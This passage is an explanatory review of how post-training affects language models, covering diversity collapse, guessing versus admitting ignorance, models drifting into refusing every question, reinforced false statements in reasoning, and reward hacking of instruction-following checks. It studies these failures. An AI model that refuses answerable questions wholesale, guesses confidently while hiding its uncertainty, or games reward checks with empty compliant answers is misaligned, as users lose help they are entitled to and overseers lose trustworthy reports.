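Pass@k measures variety only through its effect on correct answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the answers directly. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including mathematics, coding, summaries and stories. They sampled 16 answers for each prompt and used a separate network to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

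Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. Six others, called RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
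|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss happened before reinforcement learning began. Think's fine-tuning data came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the sharp drop. Instruct began its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, and its more varied data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The evidence for their explanation is indirect, because Think and Instruct also differed in other ways.

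The effect on a single task can be larger than the average over 15 tasks. In the Instruct version, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

Among the RL-Zero versions, the one trained on checkable instructions, such as a required format, kept 99% of the original diversity on average. The one trained on code, with a reward for passing tests, kept 88%, and those trained on mathematics fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the more narrowly a reward defines success, the more variety it removes. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of runs, and the training problems differed along with the rewards.

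All six also trained without a KL penalty, which in theory allows a complete collapse. Their training probably stopped long before that point, since they had improved much less than the other versions, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

### Good stories that resemble one another

A model's individual stories can get better while its stories as a group become more alike. In the Olmo 3 study, a judging model preferred stories by the final Think and Instruct versions to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 of the pretrained model's stories had as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from either final version had only as much as about 2.6. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the variety, but their stories were no better than the pretrained model's. Quality and variety can also decline together.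 Training with Baldo and colleagues' reward model for stories eventually made the stories both worse and more repetitive.

For Think's stories, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct words and phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

Lanchantin and colleagues show the same problem in a much simpler task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. More than 10% of the 10,000 responses used the name Astrid. Each of those responses is acceptable, and the reward checked only the output's format, so it gave every correctly formatted response the same score. Preference training with this reward made the responses less varied.

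### Training methods that preserve variety

To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues changed the examples used in preference training. The usual method teaches a model to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. Theirs teaches the model to prefer the rarest good response to the most common poor one. In the task with invented people, this gave up to 45.6% more diversity than ordinary preference training. They also report that stories became 74.6% more diverse, with about the same quality.

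Song and colleagues gave the policy a bonus reward for answers it had rarely given before. If the policy has given the same final answer to a problem N times, the bonus is 1/√N. This helped the policy solve more of the training problems but didn't reliably improve its test results, perhaps because it also rewarded repeated wrong answers. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the policy has given it four times, and a penalty after that. Another version penalised repeated answers within the same batch. Both versions beat ordinary GRPO on test problems at nearly every k from 1 to 32.

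Zhou's protection works on individual problems. If the starting model fails a problem on all eight tries, training on that problem uses only a KL penalty and no reward. In Zhou's experiment this raised both pass@1 and pass@256, so at least some of the variety that ordinary GRPO destroyed did not have to be lost to improve accuracy.

Dang and colleagues found that pass@k can also fall during supervised fine-tuning while pass@1 rises. They averaged the weights of the latest checkpoint with those of an early one, which recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also raised pass@1. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, also increased variety but reduced accuracy.

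Methods designed to preserve diversity may protect only the kind of variety that their developers measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, found that the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories became less varied even when the model trained with such methods. Stories about a lighthouse keeper, a chess player and a baker could use very different words and still all open with the weather and move from grief to hope. Measures based on vocabulary or overall meaning could easily miss this similarity.

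The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data contain slight, unstated preferences for certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies. This fits the two-answer example, where a score gap of 0.1 became odds of 148 to 1. If readers slightly favour hopeful endings, a model can learn to write almost no other kind, even if no reader wanted every story to end that way.

### When less variety is an improvement

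Some of the variety in a model's answers consists of mistakes, so diversity can fall because the model makes fewer of them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again using only the correct answers. They still found 83% of the decline for instructions with a checkable format, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% on one coding test, and less than 10% on another. On that last test, diversity had fallen mostly because the models wrote fewer faulty programs.

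The value of variety among correct answers depends on how people use the model. If someone asks for the dose of a medicine, every correct answer should agree, and different wording adds little. Variety is more useful when a program can check many attempts, as with code or formal proofs, because one unusual success is enough. Variety also helps further training, because reinforcement learning can build only on answers that the policy still produces. Dang and colleagues found that GRPO worked better when it started from their averaged model than from the last fine-tuned checkpoint.

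Consistency is harmful when a model's most common answer is wrong. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained Olmo 3 model's accuracy by 24 points, while Think, which was already far more accurate, gained only 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same procedure lowered every model's accuracy because their answers converged on the misconception.

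Someone who asks for one bedtime story may never notice the loss of diversity, because the trained model writes a better story than it did before training. The sameness becomes a problem when one person asks for twenty ideas, or when thousands of people ask for one story each and receive versions of the same plot.

Variety matters most on questions where people reasonably disagree. The Think model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. Some of that loss may be harmless convergence in wording, because the model's answers still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can show that answers have become more alike, but not which points of view have disappeared.

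## Loss of rare-fact recall and of the ability to admit ignorance

A model that answers fewer questions about obscure facts correctly after training hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. A test that marks each answer right or wrong can't distinguish three changes:

- The model has lost the fact, and no number of tries will bring it back.
- The model can still give the right answer but seldom does, because a different answer has become more likely.
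- The model has become more or less willing to say "I don't know".

Sampling many answers helps separate the first two. If the right answer turns up in 2 of 128 tries, the model probably still holds the fact. If it never turns up, the fact may be gone or just very unlikely to appear. Lucky guesses complicate this, since 128 guesses at a town's country will often include the right one.

Researchers can detect a change in willingness to answer by comparing a test that lets the model decline with one that doesn't. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model they had trained to avoid false statements, using PopQA, a set of questions about mostly little-known subjects. When allowed to decline, the model did so on 55% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer, it got 20.6%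 right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had become more cautious but still had the knowledge. However, the researchers stopped training if any of their general benchmarks, including this one, fell by more than 10%, so the results were unlikely to show a large loss.

### Why guessing pays

A typical verifiable reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p on average, so even a very poor guess has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

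Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 otherwise. It knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the other 60 correctly. If it declines those 60, it gets 40 right and none wrong, for an average reward of 0.40. If it guesses, it can expect 46 right answers and 54 wrong ones, for an average of 0.46. Training reward rises slightly, and held-out reward rises by the same amount on similar questions, even though more than half of the model's answers are now false.

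A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Chance of being right needed to justify answering |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% |
| 1 | Above 50% |
| 3 | Above 75% |
| 9 | Above 90% |

With a penalty of 1, guessing on all 60 unknown questions would lower the average reward from 0.40 to −0.08. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule that keeps the numbers small. For a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper cautions that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

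GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. If 4 of 16 answers are right and 12 are wrong, the right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The same happens in a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare in the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026).

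They removed the division, limited the size of the largest penalties during training, and stated the required accuracy in each prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model then declined about 19% of questions when the required accuracy was 10% and 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the requirement, but its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was still below 90%.

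### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models without a penalty, using PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply earned no reward. The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary number.

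All four models refused less often after training. Shi and colleagues report that refusal rates can fall by more than 80%. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, a fall of 73%.

In a second set of runs, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares refusal rates after the two kinds of training:

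| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate of 85% is far above its original 30%, so the new problems did more than restore its earlier behavior. The smallest model needed a larger share of these problems in its training data. When they made up 30% of the data, its average refusal rate on unanswerable questions reached about 90%.

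With a 10% share, accuracy on ordinary mathematics tests mostly fell by 5 points or less. The largest decline was 10 points, on a test of only 40 problems. With a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on those tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. These questions, such as where all aliens are located, were all unanswerable, so a model that refused every one would score 100%. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so they did not measure how often the new training made a model refuse to state a fact it knew.

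### Refusing everything

A penalty for errors can cause the opposite failure, in which the model refuses too often. Suppose a model answers every question and is right 40% of the time. It gains 1 point for each correct answer, loses 3 for each error, and would get 0 for refusing. Its average reward is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%, but refusing every question also raises the average to 0.

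Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how training can make a model drift towards refusing every question. The same weights affect whether the model answers each question, so when many hard questions push it towards refusal, it also refuses easy ones. The drift occurs only if answering everything loses points on average. It would not occur if the model could adjust its willingness to answer each question separately.

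Once a model refuses almost every time, neither the reward nor a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting behaviour, changes it much. If the model answers with probability P, the gradients of both the reward and the penalty for that decision contain the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.001 when P is 0.1%.

Within ten updates, the penalty for errors made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions that it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually began answering again, but Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once. Their theory for full written responses also assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, which isn't true of an ordinary language model.

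The average training reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so the curve looks like progress. A plot of the share of questions answered would show the collapse. To fix this, Che and colleagues trained the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and scored it on how accurate that confidence was. A separate rule then withheld low-confidence answers when people used the model. This improved accuracy and calibration, and more questions were answered.

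### False statements inside right answers

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The reward usually depends on the final answer alone, but the update makes every part of a successful rollout more likely. If a model's reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona but its final answer correctly names the mountain, training also reinforces the false statement about its location.

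Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn the false statements in their own reasoning. They trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of factual questions. TriviaQA covers general trivia, and QuALITY asks about articles and short books that the models had already been trained on. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement.

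For each training question, the researchers picked a rollout with the right final answer, and GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement from its reasoning. They put the statement in a multiple-choice question with three other false options and measured how often the model chose it. The memorisation score is the average of this rate at later checkpoints minus the rate at the last checkpoint before the model wrote the statement. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with false statements from questions the model never trained on.

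| Questions | Change for statements in rewarded rollouts | Change for held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 points | +0.47 points |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 points | −0.13 points |
| Average | +4.83 points | +0.17 points |

The held-out statements were subject to the same changes in the model but received no reward, so the difference is good evidence that reinforcement caused the increase. A second measurement, which did not use multiple choice, gave a similar result. The models' probability of generating the reinforced statements rose sharply after the update, with no comparable rise for the held-out ones.

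The models also learned statements that they corrected later in the same reasoning. On TriviaQA, the scores for corrected and uncorrected statements differed by at most 0.18 points.

Statements from harder questions had higher scores, and Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's scaling may be the reason. In a group of eight rollouts, a single right answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven right answers gets 0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in the only successful rollout.

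Reinforcement learning also made the models less likely to reject the false statements. When "None of the above" replaced one of the other options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training than before. A small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 lowered the average memorisation score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points. Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test a stronger penalty in that comparison.

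Meanwhile, accuracy on test questions improved for both datasets, so a developer watching held-out reward would have had no reason to look for learned falsehoods. The practical harm is uncertain because, as the researchers acknowledge, picking a familiar falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. A rise in false statements also does not prove that the model has lost any true ones.

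### Detailed answers and true answers

A judging model that rates overall quality may reward false details directly. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with a judge that rated responses from 0 to 10. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 66.2% to 68.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Both models scored slightly higher than before on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality.

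When the researchers corrected a factual error in one response, the judge's score rose by only 0.1. They conclude that the judge rewarded thorough coverage more than accuracy. On short factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell by 1.5 to 2.2 points, so the harm didn't extend to them.

Their own method compares each response with documents retrieved from the web. The reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of false claims in long answers fell to 37.5%, and its rate of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

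This reward is as high for "I don't know" as for a right answer, so declining is never worse than guessing, and a model could maximise the reward by refusing everything. Chen and colleagues relied on a KL penalty to prevent this. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses.

A reward for the proportion of supported claims reduced false claims in long answers to 40.6%, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 as the responses became vaguer or included true but irrelevant statements.

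### Training that improves recall

Reinforcement learning can also make facts easier to recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to answer factual questions without written reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training, so the models couldn't improve by memorising the training answers.

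| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The gains on PopQA are the most relevant here because many of its questions concern obscure subjects. SimpleQA is the exception, because the models almost never answered its questions correctly before training, so the reward had few correct answers to reinforce.

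To find out where the improvement came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained models. Among test questions that a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, but only 6% to 13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. When the researchers drew 256 answers per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones. This suggests that training mostly made existing knowledge easier to produce.

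The most useful training questions were those that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training questions, yet training on them alone recovered 83% of the gain from the full set. Training on an equal number of questions that the model answered correctly at least half the time recovered 31%, and training on a third group, with 3 to 64 right answers, recovered 70%. These gains overlap, so the percentages can't be added as shares of the total.

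A model can learn from such questions because it may still occasionally produce the right answer. If the probability of that answer is 1 in 500, a set of 128 samples will miss it 77% of the time, but repeated rollouts during training will probably find it. In reasoning tasks, however, training can leave some rare correct answers unsampled and make them even rarer.

Better guessing could explain part of the improvement. A model might learn to name a common profession when it doesn't know a person's actual one. The reward also gives no credit for declining to answer, and accuracy figures don't show whether the models became less willing to admit ignorance.

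Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, also found improved recall in a controlled experiment. They trained two Qwen3 models on PopQA questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large text corpus used as a stand-in for the models' pretraining data. They then tested the models on facts that appeared often in that corpus but that the models had failed to recall in three attempts. The training and test questions covered different kinds of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author.

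Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1% for the smaller model and 7.05% for the larger one. Some increase was likely by chance alone, because the researchers had selected questions that the models had missed. But supervised training on the same data reached less than 1%, so chance probably explains little of the increase. The test facts were common in the text, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about rare ones.

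Zhang and colleagues also compared publicly released reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The reasoning models scored up to 13 points higher on PopQA, but these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the models may have differed in other parts of their training.

### Does training on other tasks erase rare facts?

These findings are compatible because the researchers rewarded and measured different things. Rewarding right answers to factual questions can improve a model's recall of facts while also reinforcing false statements in its reasoning, as it did in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments. Rewarding only right answers in mathematics can make a model less willing to say "I don't know", whether or not it has forgotten any facts.

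There is very little direct evidence that reinforcement learning on other tasks reduces recall of rare facts. None of these experiments trained a model only on mathematics or code and then measured how many obscure facts it could still recall when it had to answer. The closest is Chen and colleagues' experiment, which trained models with a general quality judge, although its prompts did call for facts. When the models had to answer PopQA questions, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 19.2% for the larger model and from 16.4% to 16.0% for the smaller one. These changes are too small to establish a loss.

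Indirect evidence is mixed. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that released reasoning models often do worse than their base models on tests of perception and robustness. Those tests don't measure recall of rare facts, and the reasoning models may differ from their base models in more than reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning reduced performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning did, across several models and tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same for models with similar performance on the new task. It also found that forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning may therefore cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on average, but a long run that moves far from the starting model could still cause substantial forgetting.

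Interference between similar facts is one way training could weaken a model's recall of facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used supervised training to teach models new facts. The models' accuracy on other facts they had known well fell by about 15 points. Training only on familiar facts caused no such decline. The decline was greatest when the new facts involved names that resembled existing ones. When the new facts used random identifiers instead, there was almost no decline, even with a million of them.

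If reinforcement learning works the same way, training on algebra problems should do little harm to a model's memory of medieval bishops. Training on false statements about similar people and places would be more likely to harm it. But Kaplan and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, and they measured forgetting on facts the models had known reliably, so the effect on rare facts could be larger or smaller.

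## Loss of instruction-following and other skills outside the reward

A user asks a model to solve a mathematics problem in French, in under 100 words, with the answer in bold. The model writes 900 words of English and reaches the right number. A checker that checks only the number gives this response the same full reward as a short, correct solution in French.

A reward that is indifferent to a request for French pushes the model away from French only when ignoring the request makes a right answer more likely. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts follow the instructions and 3 of them are right, while 6 of the 8 that ignore the instructions are right, perhaps because they have more room to work through the problem. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 0.88 and each wrong one −1.13. The advantages add up to −3.0 for the compliant rollouts and +3.0 for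 the others, so the update favours ignoring the instructions. If both groups were right equally often, both sums would be zero.

When the training problems contain no instructions beyond the task itself, a decline in instruction-following is more likely to be drift than a trade-off. Training can also weaken instruction-following by making the model reason for longer. Thousands of tokens may then separate an instruction from the final answer, and the model may give the instruction less weight.

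### Mathematics problems with instructions attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of this kind of compliance. It has 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level, each with one, two or three constraints that a program can check. The 15 basic constraints cover length, language and key words, format, and fixed opening or closing phrases. Hard accuracy is the share of responses that meet every constraint, and soft accuracy is the average share of constraints met. A 150-word solution that was in French and had its answer in bold, as required, but exceeded its word limit would count as 0 towards hard accuracy and 0.67 towards soft accuracy.

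The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of only 50.7%. Size didn't guarantee compliance, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 44.1% and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 41.4%. These scores don't show whether training made the models worse, so Fu and colleagues also trained four models on mathematics themselves. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions from a larger reasoning model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for right answers. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF:

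| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

Average mathematics scores rose in all four runs that used only reinforcement learning, while compliance with instructions fell. This is the pattern of silent reward hacking, but three of the declines are tiny, at 2, 4 and 8 responses out of 420. Only the decline for Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 compliant responses to 44, is clearly larger than chance would produce. All four models followed few instructions before training, so the experiment is limited evidence about models that people already rely on to follow instructions.

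In another experiment, Fu and colleagues continued training a small reasoning model with different limits on the length of its rollouts. Rollouts that exceeded the limit received no reward.

| Limit during training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 39.9% | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3 |
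| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8 |

Instruction compliance mostly fell as the token limit rose. Hard accuracy at the shortest and longest limits differed by 20 responses, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered compliance without improving performance in mathematics.

In ordinary responses, too, the models followed fewer instructions when their reasoning was longer. Problem difficulty could explain this, because harder problems tend to need more reasoning and the models also followed fewer instructions on them. Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. On the same set of school problems, soft accuracy declined steadily as they did this more often.

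Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered the share of problems it solved from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had been ignoring, so at least part of the problem is its default behaviour.

### Compliance can fall without any training

The experiments with "Wait" and with repeated constraints did not change the models' weights. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by giving 15 models the same instructions with and without a request to reason step by step before answering. They tested the models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints such as a minimum word count, and on ComplexBench, which combines constraints that depend on one another.

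Asking models to reason lowered compliance with instructions for all but one model on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. The drop varied greatly. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

Li and colleagues read the responses in which reasoning had made a difference. Reasoning helped with exacting requirements, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on content and missed a simple constraint, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a response meant to be entirely in another language. With reasoning, the models also placed lower attention weights on the words that stated the constraints while writing their answers. The researchers suggest that this at least partly explains the harm.

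Much of the loss was recoverable. Using a small classifier to select which prompts needed reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to check and revise its answer raised its score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above its 63.6% without reasoning.

These findings complicate comparisons between checkpoints, but they aren't evidence that reinforcement learning damages a model's ability to follow instructions. If training leads a model to reason for longer, its compliance may fall for the same reason Llama's did, even if its ability is intact. Developers can check for this by giving both checkpoints the same limit on reasoning.

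### A higher average with fewer prompts covered

A newer experiment found that mathematics training can improve average compliance. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems with a reward for the right final answer. They then sampled 32 responses to each prompt in IFEval and in a similar test, IFBench. The changes are in percentage points:

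| Model | Test | Average compliance | Prompts with at least one compliant response in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

After training, the model tended to either always or never follow prompts that it had previously followed some of the time. Users who ask once are better off on average, and a developer who tests each prompt once will record an improvement. The harm appears when someone later tries to train the model to follow the prompts it now never follows, because no rollout contains a compliant response to reinforce.

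Wei and colleagues also ran a 290-prompt version of MathIF on separately trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. After mathematics training, the share of correct answers rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, but strict compliance barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. On *ReasonIF* (2025), which tests whether models obey instructions about the reasoning itself, strict compliance fell from 23.9% to 23.5%. These results don't replicate the decline that Fu and colleagues found, but they don't rule it out, because each rests on a single training run, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

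Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller in newer commercial models. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested models on business tasks in which instructions compete with long reference documents. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, did substantially better than two earlier reasoning models, o4-mini (812 violations) and DeepSeek R1 (1,061). The models differ in much more than their reasoning, so the comparison can't identify the cause, but it shows that a model can both reason well and follow instructions well.

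### Rewarding compliance directly

The obvious remedy is to reward following instructions as well as answering correctly. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on a mixture of mathematics problems, science questions and requests with up to five constraints. A program checked constraints that had a definite test, such as valid JSON. For constraints such as imitating an author's style, they trained a small reward model and did not need a stronger model as a judge. The positive examples were the reasoning model's own responses to requests that included the constraint, and the negative examples were its responses to the same requests without it.

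After training, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval and from 55.2% to 60.7% on ComplexBench, whose constraints differed from those in training. Its average over six general benchmarks stayed at 52.0%, as gains on other tests offset small declines on two competition mathematics tests, from 51.2% to 49.9% and from 38.7% to 36.0%. Instruction-following improved greatly with little loss of reasoning ability, so most of the conflict between the two seems avoidable.

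The training mixture included mathematics and science problems to protect those abilities. Wei and colleagues trained models without such problems, using only constraint checks, and the models began to open their responses to mathematics problems with the word "Answer" instead of a derivation. The share of competition problems that a model solved at least once in k tries fell throughout training for every k from 4 to 32. The trained models could solve more problems in 32 tries when they were forced to begin as the original model would have, or with a derivation, so they had kept some mathematical skill that their new openings prevented them from using.

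Wei and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics and then on constraints, with KL penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.12. The largest coefficient mostly preserved the model's mathematical ability but gave the smallest gains in compliance with the constraints. Weaker penalties only delayed the decline in mathematics.

Constraint checks can also reward a response that hardly answers the question. In the French example, a checker that counted words and looked for French and bold type would accept "**Je ne sais pas**". In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show that even frontier models can get full marks for responses with little content. In publicly released models, training on such checks raised compliance but lowered the quality of the responses. When they added a bonus for response quality, based on a model's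 likelihoods, compliance still improved and quality stayed close to or above its starting level.

### The alignment tax and image understanding

Developers noticed this kind of loss well before they trained models to reason. The 2022 InstructGPT paper used the term "alignment tax" for a decline on some public language benchmarks after training with human feedback. The loss wasn't silent, because the developers had run those benchmarks. To reduce it, they mixed updates on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

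*Beyond Reasoning Gains* describes a modern equivalent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. During training on visual reasoning problems without a KL penalty, the model's score fell from 65.1 to 57.6 on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that a description refers to. The score dropped below its starting level after about 100 steps.

The proposed remedy, called RECAP, adds general tasks to the training mix, such as locating objects and reading text in images. It gives each task a score s, which is higher if the task is still improving or its results fluctuate, and then weights the task in proportion to exp(s/5). The table compares it with the same mixture under equal weights:

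| Test | Before | Reasoning only | General tasks, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (marking parts of images) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| MathVerse (visual mathematics) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

Adding general tasks was enough to restore the LISA score, but with equal weights the model gained less in mathematics. RECAP avoided this smaller gain. It is a little surprising that the weights made so much difference, because late in training the scores differed by about 0.3, which makes one task's weight only about 6% larger than another's. Larger differences early in the run may have mattered more.

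The original loss was also narrow. Reasoning-only training lowered scores on two of the nine benchmarks the researchers reported and raised them on the other seven, including VizWiz, which has little to do with formal reasoning. An average over all nine would have shown a clear improvement.

Some apparent losses in such comparisons may be formatting failures. Vision-R1-7B, a released reasoning model, scored 0.00 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Random guessing would score higher, so the grader probably couldn't parse its answers.

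RECAP protected image skills by training on them. This is sensible if developers know which skills the model might lose, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep skills left out of the training mix.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

*RL's Razor*, which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, provides the strongest general evidence against widespread loss. It argues that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model because the model learns from its own responses. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy examples from elsewhere, which can pull it in any direction.

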